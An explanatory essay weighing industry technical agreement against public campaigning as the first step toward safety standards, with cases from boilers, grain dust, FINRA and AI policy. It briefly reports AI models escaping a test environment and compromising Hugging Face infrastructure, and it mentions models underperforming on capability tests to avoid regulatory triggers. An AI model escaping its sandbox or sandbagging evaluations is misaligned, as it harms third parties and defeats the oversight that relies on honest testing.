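# Industry Agreement and Public Campaigns: Which Should Come First in Setting Safety Standards

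## What does it mean for agreement or campaigning to come first?

A safety standard is a written requirement for a product, a process or an organisation, specific enough that an inspector can check compliance. It may set the thickness of a boiler plate, the number of lifeboats on a ship or the training a reactor operator needs.

Most of the standards that govern dangerous technologies come from technical agreement and public advocacy. Technical agreement is when developers and regulators come to accept the same measure of a hazard and the same means of controlling it. Public advocacy is the organised effort of people outside industry and government to make a hazard a public issue and win binding rules. Most heavily regulated industries have seen both, but the two seldom begin together. People who want a safer technology have limited money, staff and goodwill, so they must decide which to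 attempt first. An agreement-first sequence starts with technical agreement and moves on to public advocacy, while a campaign-first sequence reverses that order.

Shipping, railways, cars, nuclear power and chemicals all provide evidence on whether agreement or campaigning should come first. The question has become pressing again in artificial intelligence, where the hazard is new and a few frontier developers have much of the knowledge about it. Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable models of their time.

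### Four events between a hazard and a rule

Four separate things can happen as a hazard comes to be regulated: somebody recognises the hazard, experts agree how to measure and control it, the public demands action, and a rule becomes binding, so that an agency or a court can punish whoever breaks it. These events can happen in almost any order, and some never happen. Saying that agreement or campaigning "came first" therefore means little unless we know which two events are being compared, and where.

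With steam boilers, the order differed from state to state. In March 1905, a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Engineers had known for decades that boilers could burst. Massachusetts had binding boiler rules within about two years of the explosion, but the American Society of Mechanical Engineers did not publish its first national boiler code until 1915. Public alarm and a binding rule therefore both came before national technical agreement in Massachusetts. Other states later wrote the engineers' code into law, so in those states the agreement came before the rule.

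People often confuse recognizing a danger with agreeing on how to prevent it. In 1905, everyone knew that a boiler could kill, but the country had no common way to calculate a safe pressure and no common rules for construction and inspection. Those took another decade. Salience, or public attention to an issue, tends to jump after an accident and then fade, so a campaign may find an audience years before or after experts have a precise standard to offer.

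### How a committee's text becomes law

Most technical agreement ends up on paper as a voluntary consensus standard: a text that a committee of interested parties writes, and that binds nobody until a law or a contract adopts it. For US federal agencies the definition comes from the White House budget office. In Circular A-119, a directive to those agencies, OMB (2016) requires five attributes of the body that runs the committee:

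- openness, so that interested parties can take part on non-discriminatory terms;
- balance, with no single interest dominating the decisions;
- due process, which includes public procedures, notice of meetings, time to review drafts and access to other participants' objections;
- an impartial appeals process for procedural complaints;
- consensus, meaning "general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity".

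A committee can therefore publish over a holdout's objection, provided it has considered the objection fairly. Balance is harder to secure than it looks from the list. OMB tells agencies to watch for barriers to membership, because fees and modes of participation can keep out small firms, public interest groups and the general public. These barriers are one route to capture, in which a regulator or standards body serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. Capture can happen without bribery, simply because some groups can afford to send an engineer to the meetings year after year and others can't.

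American law favors these committees. In the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*, the U.S. Congress told federal agencies they "shall use" the standards of voluntary consensus bodies to carry out their policies. President Clinton signed the act in March 1996, and the Department of Energy describes it as continuing the executive branch's shift, begun in the 1980s, from developing its own standards to using other people's. An agency may depart from this rule if a consensus standard would conflict with the law or be "otherwise impractical", but its head must then send an explanation to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). OMB has received a yearly summary of these departures since 1997, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2023).

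The exception is broad. OMB counts a standard as impractical if it would be inadequate, ineffectual or less useful than another, so an agency that finds the industry's text too weak can refuse it, but it must explain why. In practice, the policy still favors agreement first, because even when a campaign has won a statute, the agency that fills in the details must check whether a committee has already written a standard.

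The usual way to adopt that text is incorporation by reference. The agency cites a particular edition of the standard in its regulation without reprinting it, and firms must then obey the standard as if it were printed there. A later edition binds no one until the agency adopts it too, so OMB presses agencies to review these references and keep them current. Access to the text is disputed because the standards body often keeps the copyright, and the law requires only that the text be "reasonably available" to the people it affects. When OMB consulted on its revision, some respondents wanted every standard with legal force to be free online, while others defended the existing law and pointed out that many bodies already offered free read-only copies. OMB left the meaning of the phrase to the Office of the Federal Register, which requires agencies to summarise the material and say where readers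 can find it. Access matters to campaigners because the operative part of a safety law may be in a document that the government does not print.

The European Union reaches a similar result in the opposite order. An EU product law states essential requirements in general terms, and the European Commission then asks one of the three recognised European standards organisations to write a harmonised standard that supplies the detail. Once the Commission has published a reference to that standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product which follows it meets the corresponding legal requirements. A manufacturer may prove compliance another way, though this is usually harder. The binding rule therefore comes before the technical agreement, and if the standard is late, companies have legal duties but no settled way to show that they have met them.

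### Self-regulation, with and without a supervisor

Under self-regulation, an industry writes and enforces its own rules, with or without a government supervisor. American film studios, for example, have run their own age ratings since 1968, and no federal agency approves the criteria or punishes a studio that releases a film without a rating. Such schemes last as long as the companies find them worthwhile. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Dynamics of Self Regulatory Adjudication* (2025) observes that self-regulation often lets an industry avoid less flexible government rules, which is one common reason companies find it worthwhile. Companies are forestalling when they adopt a voluntary standard to remove the demand for a law.

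American stockbrokers work under supervised self-regulation. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private not-for-profit organisation funded by its members' fees, writes rules for brokerage firms, examines the firms and can expel people from the trade. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, supervises it. FINRA is the model for a planned standards body in AI.

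*Securities Regulation* (2024), by Congress's audit office, the GAO, describes how that supervision works. FINRA oversaw more than 3,300 firms as of 2022. SEC staff check each rule FINRA proposes against the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, then approve or reject it. They also inspect FINRA's programmes, and began 21 inspections in the fiscal years 2021 to 2023. In addition, they review particular FINRA examinations of brokers, often after other SEC staff have found deficiencies that FINRA may have missed.

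The board is a further safeguard. In January 2026 FINRA listed 12 seats for public governors, 10 for the industry and one for its chief executive. Public governors may not have a material business relationship with a broker, according to FINRA's *Serving Investors and Members* (2024). The public majority originated in a scandal. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026) recounts that in 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had failed to oversee the Nasdaq stock market properly and that market makers, the dealers who quote prices there, had exercised undue influence over its regulatory work. This was capture, and the SEC responded with 14 undertakings, including a guaranteed place for public and non-industry representatives.

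On 2 November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two seats. It argues that its predecessor's sale of Nasdaq in 2006 removed the conflict of interest behind the old order, and that staff independence and SEC oversight would remain. The request shows that a protection can be reopened thirty years after the scandal that produced it, when few people outside the industry are paying attention.

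Critics disagree about whether FINRA is too close to its members or too far from them. Hester Peirce (2017), in *The United States of America*, argued that it is not really a self-regulatory body, because its governance makes it less accountable to the industry than such a body would be, and it also has considerable independence from the SEC. Some members of Congress would transfer all its powers to the SEC. One technology executive who sells to the industry told The Daily Upside, in *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA*, that brokers and advisers would welcome the change because the SEC has fewer rules. This is thin evidence, since he was relaying what clients had told him, but it is a reason not to assume that self-regulation always means lighter regulation.

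### Inside and outside strategy

People who try to change a standard can use an inside strategy, which relies on private access to decision-makers, or an outside strategy, which puts public pressure on them. Technical agreement tends to rely on inside strategies and public advocacy on outside ones. But campaign groups may also meet privately with ministers, and companies may buy television advertising to oppose a bill.

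The two strategies also affect each other. An insider who joins a public protest may not be invited to the next meeting, while pressure from outsiders may make the insider's modest proposal seem more reasonable. Social movement researchers call one version of this the radical flank effect, meaning the help or harm that a movement's most radical groups do to its moderate ones. Industry concentration, the degree to which a few firms hold most of a sector's output or capability, also matters because it determines how many people an insider has to persuade and how few refusals could block an agreement.

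### How to judge a sequence, and why cases are hard to compare

Four measures can distinguish a good sequence from a bad one. The simplest is the number of years between recognition of the hazard and a binding rule. The quality of the rule's content also matters, because a quick rule does little good if it is empty. OMB's guidance to agencies offers a useful checklist for judging content, covering how much a standard protects health and safety, whether its wording has too little or too much detail, whether the agency can enforce it, and whether it specifies the result to achieve or only the method.

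Compliance comes next, and even a well-staffed supervisor struggles to measure it. The SEC recently began to assess its own oversight of FINRA, partly by how often FINRA agrees to fix the faults inspectors find and how promptly it does so. GAO reports that the SEC could not assess promptness for fiscal year 2023 because no finding that year was serious enough to count. That may mean FINRA was running well, or that the inspectors looked in the wrong places.

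The last measure, harm prevented, matters most but is the least directly visible in records, because it requires an estimate of what would have happened without the rule. The four measures can also give conflicting results. For example, a legislature may pass a law within a year but leave it vague, or a committee that takes its time may produce an excellent standard that half the industry ignores.

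Another difficulty in comparing industries is that disasters often set off both processes at once. The Brockton explosion alarmed both legislators and engineers, so the legislators could finish first without public pressure having caused the engineers to act. History books also make campaigning look more effective than it was, because a successful campaign leaves a statute, hearings and memoirs, while a failed one may leave only a few leaflets. Quiet agreement looks less effective than it was, because the accidents that a good standard prevented leave no record.

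Despite these difficulties, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, publicly asked in 2023 for case studies of standards in other industries that could inform work on AI, and offered to arrange payment for them. He reasoned that standards usually take a very long time to form and spread, that advanced AI might arrive sooner, and that anyone hoping to speed up the process should learn how it had gone elsewhere. One reader replied that most precedents might not fit AI well, because people in many industries roughly agree on what counts as safe, whereas nobody knows how to verify that a sufficiently powerful AI system is safe.

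Karnofsky's 2024 collection lists about forty studies, on subjects from laboratory biosafety and nuclear power to bank capital and payment-card security. He had asked for failures as well as successes, but said he was most interested in private standards, above all those that helped shape later regulation. The list reflects that interest, and only one entry, on the fair trade movement, is explicitly about a social movement. The collection is therefore more useful for studying committees and regulators than for studying what campaigns achieve.

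## Why might technical agreement need to come first?

The simplest reason to seek technical agreement before public advocacy is that a legislature can outlaw a hazard without knowing how to control it, but a factory inspector needs something to measure. People who favour this order also argue that political opportunities pass too quickly for experts to wait for one before starting work, that public conflict makes companies stop sharing what they know, and that a popular movement can't easily change its demands when the technology changes.

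### An inspector needs something to check

In the third week of December 1977, explosions at three American grain elevators and two feed mills killed 59 people and injured 48. Grain elevators are buildings that store grain and lift it between bins and vehicles. Moving grain raises dust, and a dense cloud of it can explode. The first blast is often small, but it throws dust from floors and beams into the air, which fuels bigger explosions.

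In *Setting Safety Standards* (1990), the political scientist Ross Cheit describes how the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace regulator, cited companies over grain dust without having a rule on it. OSHA had to rely on a general duty clause, which required it to prove that the industry recognised the hazard. Its evidence was often a voluntary standard from the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), under which dust "shall be removed concurrently with operations". Members of the committee responsible for that sentence laughed when asked what it meant. Companies contested nearly every citation, and OSHA lost almost every appeal, in some cases because the standard was too vague.

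OSHA concluded that it needed a numerical limit on dust because, as one official put it, "You've got to have a number for it to be enforceable." A National Academy of Sciences panel suggested that operators should act whenever dust lay deeper than a sixty-fourth of an inch over 200 square feet, and OSHA eventually chose an eighth of an inch. Neither figure came purely from science. Experiments suggested that a layer a hundredth of an inch deep could spread a flame, some companies' own rules already used an eighth, and the panel settled on a figure in between. A law may therefore need agreement only on a threshold that an inspector can measure and an agency can defend.

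Britain had a similar problem when it required ships to carry a load line before the law specified where to paint it. The essay *AI Regulation* examines four American proposals for regulating AI (disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing) and warns that lawyers may propose rules that are technically impossible, while computer scientists may propose fixes that are infeasible or illegal. For example, requiring audits of AI models achieves little until someone decides what the auditors should test.

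The grain case also shows a weakness in this argument, because early agreement there produced a standard whose most important rule, on cleaning, was too vague to check. The NFPA first appointed a committee on grain dust after a series of explosions in 1919 and 1921, so the experts had a text more than fifty years before OSHA considered writing one. Cheit concludes that they kept the cleaning rule vague partly because a precise one would help plaintiffs after an explosion. The two largest explosions of 1977 each led to settlements of about $25 million.

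A law can also set a duty first and leave the details to a regulator. OSHA's general duty clause shows how badly this can work when nobody has supplied the details, though OSHA had the power to write them. The European Union's AI Act is a more recent example. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this publicly and, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also told the European AI Office. That doesn't prove the Act compelled the disclosure, and LawAI's full title adds "If We're Lucky". But Europe had a designated regulator to receive the report, while some assessments suggest that American state laws may be ill-equipped for such an event.

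### Four hazards with two standards each

Cheit's wider aim was to test the common belief that private safety standards are too lenient and government ones too strict. Studying either kind alone would have left him without a benchmark, since nobody can calculate the proper level of safety. He therefore looked for hazards for which a private body and a federal agency had each written a standard somewhat independently. Few such pairs exist, and he chose four.

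| Hazard | Private standard | Government standard |
|---|---|---|
| Dust explosions in grain elevators | NFPA | OSHA |
| Woodstoves | Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a product-testing body | Consumer Product Safety Commission, labelling only |
| Gas space heaters | A committee under the American Gas Association Laboratories | Consumer Product Safety Commission |
| Fires aboard aircraft | NFPA | Federal Aviation Administration |

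He excluded trade associations and picked private bodies with good reputations, because he wanted to see private standards at their best. He conducted 72 interviews and compared how strict each standard was, what it would cost, what harm it might prevent and how its writers reached their decisions. Estimates of the OSHA grain rule's annual cost ranged from $113 million, by OSHA's consultants, to $240 million, by the industry. He put the benefits at between $143 million and $286 million and judged the rule worthwhile, though he admitted that the data were weak.

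The common belief was partly right. Agencies were more willing to set early deadlines, require unproven technology and interfere with managers' decisions, and more prone to overzealousness. But private standards could be surprisingly strict. The NFPA forbade operators to blow dust off walls with compressed air unless they shut down other equipment, although nobody knew of an explosion that had started that way. Cheit attributes this to the engineers on the committee, who were demanding about technical matters. When a question depended on labour costs, as cleaning did, the managers prevailed.

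Cheit's finding about timing is the most useful one for choosing a sequence. Private bodies tended to start early in the life of a problem and revise their standards as they learned. Agencies tended to arrive late, often after a disaster, and to write a single rule that they never revised. This supports starting technical work before the public is alarmed and continuing it afterwards. Cheit also recommends that agencies fill the gaps that private committees leave. However, he compared private bodies with agencies and did not test whether industry agreement or public campaigning should come first. He also studied only four pairs of standards, all involving reputable organisations, so we can't infer how a weaker industry body would behave.

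### What if delay pays?

Seeking agreement first assumes that companies want to agree. A company that saves money while there is no rule may prefer to keep talking. One NFPA committee member from a major grain company said that the committee would accept a more specific cleaning requirement if somebody could make it "scientifically logical". Yet the same standard called for operators to clean their grain driers every 168 hours, which the committee chose because it is one week. The committee asked for much better science for the more specific requirement, which would have been expensive.

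The industry's trade association also sponsored research showing that a dust layer only a hundredth of an inch thick could spread an explosion. Critics accused it of trying to block a standard, because no practical limit would look scientific if even a trace of dust were dangerous. Research can delay an agreement as well as prepare for one, and outsiders may struggle to tell which is happening.

Outside pressure did move the committee. In 1980, around the time OSHA announced it was considering a rule, the NFPA moved several requirements for grain-lifting conveyors from an optional appendix to the main text, including monitors that cut the power when a belt slows down. Some members privately acknowledged they hoped to forestall OSHA. The new text was stronger, at least for new buildings, but in this case the threat of regulation came before the agreement.

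Companies may also withdraw their support. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* describes how AI companies said throughout 2023 that they favoured regulation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate hearing that it was "essential", and within fifteen months he was lobbying against what the institute calls a minor safety provision. The institute is a critic of the industry, and supporting regulation in general is much easier than accepting a particular test. Still, the episode suggests that companies may abandon promises they made when a law looked likely if it later looks unlikely to pass. Anyone who begins with technical agreement needs a way to discourage delay, such as a deadline after which the regulator writes the rule alone.

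### Political openings are short

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of why preparation matters in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), a study of the American federal government. As Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, explain, Kingdon pictured policymaking as three streams that run separately:

- problems, which compete for officials' attention;
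- policies, the solutions that specialists develop;
- politics, which includes the national mood, changes of government and the reactions of interest groups.

Major change usually requires all three to meet during a "window of opportunity". Most windows close before anyone has used them.

Attention shifts much faster than specialists can develop a proposal. They circulate papers, hold hearings and criticise each other's drafts until a proposal looks workable, affordable and acceptable to the public and politicians. Kingdon called this process softening. Advocates who have completed it can wait for a suitable problem and attach their proposal to it. For those who haven't, attention may shift before they are ready. Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows* lists the failure of any single alternative to emerge as one reason a policy window closes. Kingdon also noticed that officials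 may give a problem sustained attention only when they know a solution exists, so preparation can help create the opening.

The American government's reaction to Mythos, an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities, is a recent example of an opening that few people had prepared for. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, a 2026 interview with the policy analyst Anton Leicht, the host observes that an administration publicly committed to leaving AI alone suddenly and dramatically intervened. Leicht's explanation is that "no capacity was built beforehand", so officials had no smaller intervention ready. He thinks the resulting arrangements are too specific to cyberattacks. Giving defenders early access to a model lets them repair their software before attackers can use the model. Early access to a model that could design new pathogens would help far less, since nobody could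 develop and stockpile vaccines against all of them in time.

Kingdon's account supports preparation more clearly than it supports agreement. A campaign group's draft bill can be a prepared solution even if every company in the industry opposes it. Kingdon also rejected the idea that policymaking runs in a fixed order, so his theory doesn't require campaigners to wait for experts to agree. The theory is hard to test, partly because it is easy to identify a policy window in hindsight, once a law has passed. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, counted 334 articles that applied the theory between 2014 and 2022, but they acknowledge complaints that such work often lacks rigour and defines its terms inconsistently.

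### Conflict can stop companies sharing data

Regulators often depend on companies for information about a hazard, and companies may give less of it when they feel under attack. In January 1980, OSHA published about 200 questions on grain elevator safety, then held hearings in three states and received more than 2,000 pages of testimony, most of it extremely negative. A National Academy of Sciences panel studying grain elevator explosions for OSHA noted the "reluctance of elevator management to cooperate". OSHA didn't issue its rule until December 31, 1987, ten years after the 1977 explosions, and a federal appeals court then told it to reconsider whether the industry could afford the cleaning requirement.

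Cheit ran into the same defensiveness. UL at first refused to let him interview its engineers, and the NFPA hesitated to give him documents or admit him to meetings. Both organisations faced regular lawsuits, a federal investigation had put standards bodies on the defensive, and a magazine had recently criticised UL. He eventually gained access through personal contacts, which is some support for a quieter approach.

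Public advocacy was only a small part of the trouble over grain, though. Much of the hostility began with OSHA's own citations, and the trade association ran its own campaign, in which it sent the agency large numbers of worksheets from elevator operators who opposed the rule. The White House budget office also held the proposal for months beyond its normal 60-day review. Political pressure helped end the delay. Senator Tom Harkin complained to the budget office's director after a fatal explosion in Burlington, Iowa, in July 1987, and again after another explosion four months later. The rule came out soon afterwards. Although conflict had made information harder to get, cooperation alone might never have produced a binding rule.

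### A movement may be stuck with its first demand

AI poses a difficulty that grain dust did not, because the technology being regulated keeps changing. *A Moving Target* (Leicht, July 2025) describes how the EU's AI Act was repeatedly designed for the technology of the day, which then changed. Lawmakers first focused on particular uses of AI, then late in the process added provisions for general-purpose models, including thresholds based on the computing power used in training. Developers soon began to improve their models by letting them compute for longer while answering, which a training threshold doesn't capture. Leicht thinks SB 1047, a California bill with similar thresholds, would have had the same problem if it had passed.

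Leicht considers two ways around this. A law could avoid technical detail and require measures that stay useful as the technology changes, such as whistleblower protection, incident reports and outside evaluations. He supports these measures but thinks they are too small for the problem. He also finds them politically awkward, because a politician who calls AI the greatest risk in history looks odd proposing a reporting requirement. Alternatively, a law could take effect only when models reach a certain capability, but he doubts the measurements this would rely on. Companies would struggle to tell when a vague trigger applied, and developers could get around a precise one by training for the test or making a model underperform on it. Legislators also get little credit for a law that has no effect when it passes. He concluded that nobody yet knew enough for comprehensive regulation, though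 he opposed a ban on state AI laws and wanted experts to keep working on better proposals.

Two months later, Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a mass movement would make the problem worse. People join a movement because of broad ideas and specific demands, and they judge its success by whether it wins those demands. A small group of experts can change its mind when the technology changes, but a movement's supporters may see a change of position as a betrayal, and the movement may split. If a movement had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, its central demand would have been unworkable by 2025. The campaign for Britain to leave the European Union united people with very different motives around a single demand, but Leicht notes that its supporters did not move easily to another cause.

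He also argues that AI safety has no visible measure of success. Road safety campaigners can judge each step, from seat belts to car design to speed limits, by the number of deaths, but nobody can observe a fall in the risk of human extinction. Some apparent victories might be harmful, such as when a company keeps an advanced model for internal use instead of releasing it. The Hugging Face breach supports this point, because it came from an internal test and limits on public release would not have prevented it.

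Without such a measure, Leicht expects other causes to take over. Arguments about loss of control are complicated, so a movement that wants many supporters must recruit people who worry about jobs, inequality, the environment or the power of technology companies. Those concerns are easier to explain and may come to direct the movement. Politicians could then satisfy a general wish for AI regulation with measures that do little about catastrophic risk. A movement could try to prevent this by leaving the details to policy organisations, but Leicht replies that politicians have less reason to expect votes for supporting a particular bill when the crowd's feelings are only loosely linked to it.

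Parts of this argument have good answers. Some movements do revise their aims. Nigel Farage campaigned for years to leave the EU, then gathered many of the same voters into a new party focused on immigration, although his record is better evidence about how to win votes than about how to write good policy. A movement could also demand something that outlasts technical change, such as a regulator with the power to stop unsafe releases. The EU's experience gives this idea some support, because the AI Act's general duties stayed in place while a separate code of practice adjusted the details.

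Leicht's two essays are also hard to combine into a case for agreement first. If experts can't yet say what a comprehensive law should contain, waiting for them to agree could take a very long time, and an agreement reached in 2023 might have set the same now-obsolete thresholds that a campaign would have. Standards for a changing technology need somebody with both the authority and the habit of revising them. Cheit found that habit much more often in private committees than in government agencies.

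### Could a movement discredit the experts?

Leicht's other worry is that a badly run movement would damage two things AI safety already has: public support and respected experts. His main evidence for the value of public support is the fight over a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 to 1 in July 2025. Figures on the populist right, including Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn, had publicly opposed it. Leicht believes the opposition worked because senators thought it was genuine. If safety funders had spent the previous year building a movement on the right, supporters of the moratorium could have dismissed the calls to senators as paid for, and officials might then have distrusted unprompted public concern as well.

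Experts could lose credibility if they are associated with protesters. Few people follow the technical debate, so a politician might first hear about AI safety from a protest, and opponents could blame its worst moments on researchers who had no part in it. Leicht accepts that moderate groups can benefit from radical ones, but only if outsiders see the two as clearly separate. He doubts outsiders would see AI safety groups that way, because the same donors might fund both kinds. He would prefer groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as Encode, a youth organisation that made progress by linking its AI work to legislation against child sexual abuse material.

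These fears are reasonable, but they rest on what might have happened in a fight that the public side won. The coalition that beat the moratorium also had no agreed safety standard to offer, which weakens the case for reaching agreement first, though stopping a bill requires much less technical agreement than writing one.

### Has 2026 borne out the prediction?

By summer 2026, much of the visible public anger about AI was directed at data centres. New York's governor issued a one-year moratorium on permits for them, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing* (2026). In his ChinaTalk interview, Leicht pointed out that the moratoriums under discussion would stop construction but not AI development. He also thought a broad coalition for a pause would struggle to agree on what to pause. People who fear for their jobs want to keep AI out of workplaces, and a company could satisfy them while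 still building more powerful models for its own use.

This fits his expectation that other concerns would dominate, but it isn't evidence for his prediction that safety advocates would build a movement and then lose control of it, because a populist coalition was already forming without them. Soon after the 2025 Senate vote, Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* quoted a commentator who said the fight had "awakened a new, populist coalition". The data-centre protests may have drawn attention away from catastrophic risk, or they may have made politicians more willing to discuss AI at all.

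Leicht's fear that experts would lose access as protests spread looks weaker. In the same month as New York's moratorium, Google DeepMind's chief executive called for a body to oversee frontier AI, and a report emerged that the White House might consider an independent regulator. Leicht said that senior officials had become worried about cyber risks and were closer to taking other catastrophic risks seriously. Mythos's abilities seem to have persuaded them more than protesters or policy papers did. This is therefore poor evidence that a movement helps, but it suggests that experts can keep their access while protests spread. Leicht expected most politicians to stay cautious until after the November 2026 midterm elections and to feel real pressure to legislate in 2027.

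## Why might public pressure need to come first?

The NFPA's grain committee strengthened its standard in 1980, around the time OSHA announced that it might write one. People who favor campaigning first think most technical agreements are reached under similar outside pressure. In their view, companies accept expensive protections when refusing would hurt them more, and refusing hurts them very little if nobody outside the industry is paying attention. They also doubt that experts alone should decide how much danger other people must live with.

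### Who decides when few people are watching

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, the political scientist Pepper Culpepper (2011) compared the rules on company takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, then examined the much more public disputes over executive pay. He concluded that on subjects few voters care about, such as takeover rules, organised managers get to make the rules because of their lobbying capacity and the deference of legislators, not because of campaign donations.

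*Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, quotes Culpepper's definition of salience as an issue's "importance to the average voter, relative to other political issues". A recession or a war can therefore push a safety problem out of politics even if nobody has become less worried about it.

Deference usually works through committees. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) explains that legislators send a difficult subject to a group of experts, but companies appoint many of those experts, and some are company managers. The result favours business, and on an obscure issue nobody is likely to object unless companies disagree with each other. Committees that write voluntary consensus standards can also favour business, whatever their rules on balanced membership. The grain committee's vague rule on cleaning is an example.

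Culpepper thinks voters can discipline politicians, but only on the few issues they have time to follow. His position falls between those of scholars who believe that voters' self-interest offsets the advantages of business and those who believe that business uses its wealth to crush all opposition. People with less money can win if they draw public attention to an issue, mainly through media coverage. Reporters' desire for a good story helps these people, even when a large company owns the newspaper.

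Public attention gives campaigners a chance of winning, but they may still lose. Swiss voters approved popular initiatives on immigration and executive pay that business had opposed. But when another initiative proposed an inheritance tax, business associations said it would kill small and medium-sized firms. The press took up that claim, which helped turn the public against the tax.

Pressure can also divide an industry. After the 2008 financial crisis, once it was clear that David Cameron's government would impose structural reforms on Britain's large banks, each bank began to worry more about its own structure than about the interests it shared with the others. Culpepper suggests that governments can use such divisions to play companies off against each other. A regulator who needs several companies to accept the same safety measure may therefore find them easier to deal with once a law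 looks certain.

Takeover law is an imperfect guide to dangerous technologies, because takeovers cause no explosions or visible victims that would draw the public's attention. Danish unions, and not only businesses, have used quiet politics successfully. Culpepper also worries about the noise populist parties make, which he calls high in volume and low in content. Such parties attack expertise. A safety campaign that attacked expertise too might weaken the industry's influence over a standard but leave nobody whom the public trusts to write it.

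### Acceptable risk is a choice

Suppose that each year one factory has a one in 100 chance of killing one of its workers, and another has a one in 10,000 chance of killing 100 people who live nearby. On average, each causes one death a century. An engineer can calculate this but can't tell a town that the two factories are equally acceptable. The workers may know about the danger and earn extra pay for it, while the neighbours may never have agreed to it. Many people would also think it worse for a town to lose 100 residents in an afternoon than one at a time over many centuries.

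These are judgements about fairness and consent, and engineers have no special authority over them. The grain dust rule involved a similar judgement. Cheit thought the rule was worthwhile, but someone who took the highest estimate of its cost and the lowest estimate of its benefits would reject it. Even perfect figures would not settle how much elevator operators should have to spend to protect their workers.

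If experts agree on a standard before any public debate, they choose for everyone else, possibly without noticing. That choice may then be hard to reverse because, by the time the public takes an interest, companies have bought equipment that meets the standard and lawyers have written it into contracts.

Campaigners who want to pause AI development make a similar argument about the burden of proof. They want developers to show that a powerful model would be safe before they build it, rather than require others to show that it would be dangerous. No experiment can settle who should carry that burden, but the choice determines what happens when the evidence is unclear.

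The public can decide how much protection it wants and who should pay for it, while engineers work out how to provide that protection. The usual objection is that public opinion about risk is unreliable, since people may fear whatever caused the latest accident and ignore a hazard that kills more people gradually. Most voters also have no view on how to set a safety valve, but they shouldn't need one to make these decisions. On this view, public debate should come before agreement on the numerical limits inspectors enforce, though not necessarily before the research people need to understand their choices.

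### How an industry forestalls a law

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) modelled forestalling with the economics of market entry. Economists had long studied how an established company discourages a competitor from entering its market. In this model, the public is the potential entrant into politics. Entry is difficult because people have to find each other, raise money, learn the subject and lobby.

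In a simplified form, the model has three steps:

1. The industry chooses a voluntary standard, which may be no standard at all.
2. The public sees the standard and decides whether to organise for a law.
3. If the public organises, the political process produces a law. Otherwise the voluntary standard remains.

The industry considers how the public would respond to a voluntary standard. Campaigning for a law is worthwhile only if the public's gain from the law, beyond what the standard already provides, exceeds the cost of organising. The industry therefore looks for the weakest standard that would make a campaign not worthwhile, and adopts it if that is cheaper than complying with the law.

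Let *V* be the value of a law to the public, *C* the cost of organising and *s* the value of the voluntary standard to the public. The public organises if *V* − *s* is greater than *C*. The weakest standard that prevents this is worth *V* − *C*, or zero if *C* is greater than *V*.

An industry that wants to keep the public out of politics does it by making the public better off, whereas an established company usually keeps a competitor out by making entry less rewarding, for instance by building enough capacity to fight a price war. The threat of a campaign can therefore improve safety even if nobody ever campaigns. This makes it hard to tell from historical records whether public pressure or industry agreement came first. A historian who finds a voluntary standard but no protests or bill might conclude that the companies agreed to it on their own, even if they did so to prevent a campaign.

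### A worked example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a law would be worth 100 to the public, organising would cost 60, and an organised public always gets its law. Without a voluntary standard, people would organise because a campaign would leave them 40 better off. If the industry had already adopted a standard worth 40, a law would add only 60, which is what organising costs, so the public would gain nothing by campaigning.

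If organising a campaign costs the public 20, an industry standard worth 40 is too weak to prevent one. A law would add another 60, leaving the public 40 better off after paying for the campaign. The industry has to offer a standard worth 80 to prevent the campaign, because a law would then add only 20, which is what organising costs.

Suppose organising again costs 60, but experts haven't agreed how to measure or control the hazard. The law might be vague, or courts might strike it down, as they did with many of OSHA's early grain dust citations. If this halves the law's expected value to 50, a campaign would cost 10 more than it could expect to win, and the industry wouldn't need to offer anything.

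Lowering the cost of organising helps the public even without technical agreement. If a law has an expected worth of 50 to the public and organising for it costs 20, the public would gain 30, so the industry must offer a standard worth 30 to prevent the law. This table shows the standard the industry must offer in each situation.

| | Organising costs 60 | Organising costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No technical agreement, so the law is worth 50 | 0 | 30 |
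| Technical agreement, so the law is worth 100 | 40 | 80 |

Pressure and agreement strengthen each other here. Technical agreement raises the industry's offer by 40 when organising is expensive and by 50 when it is cheap. Cheaper organising raises the offer by 30 without technical agreement and by 40 with it. Each has a smaller effect alone because a campaign that would lose 10 is no threat to companies, so the first 10 of any improvement only brings the campaign to the point of breaking even. Experts therefore help campaigners by making a law more enforceable, and campaigners give companies a reason to adopt what the experts recommend.

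Secrecy increases how much an industry has to promise. Suppose technical agreement exists and organising costs 60, but people credit only half of any promise because they can't check what companies do. The industry then has to promise 80 for the public to count it as 40. If organising costs 20, it has to promise 160, which is more than the law would provide. Companies in that position might do better to accept the law or let outsiders inspect them.

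In the original case, forestalling leaves the public no worse off than a law would. People get a standard worth 40, which is also what they would have had left from a law worth 100 after spending 60 on organising to get it. But this holds only if the standard lasts. A company could weaken it once the campaigners have disbanded, and people would then have to organise after all. AI companies' retreat from their 2023 support for regulation shows how quickly a position can change when the threat of a law fades.

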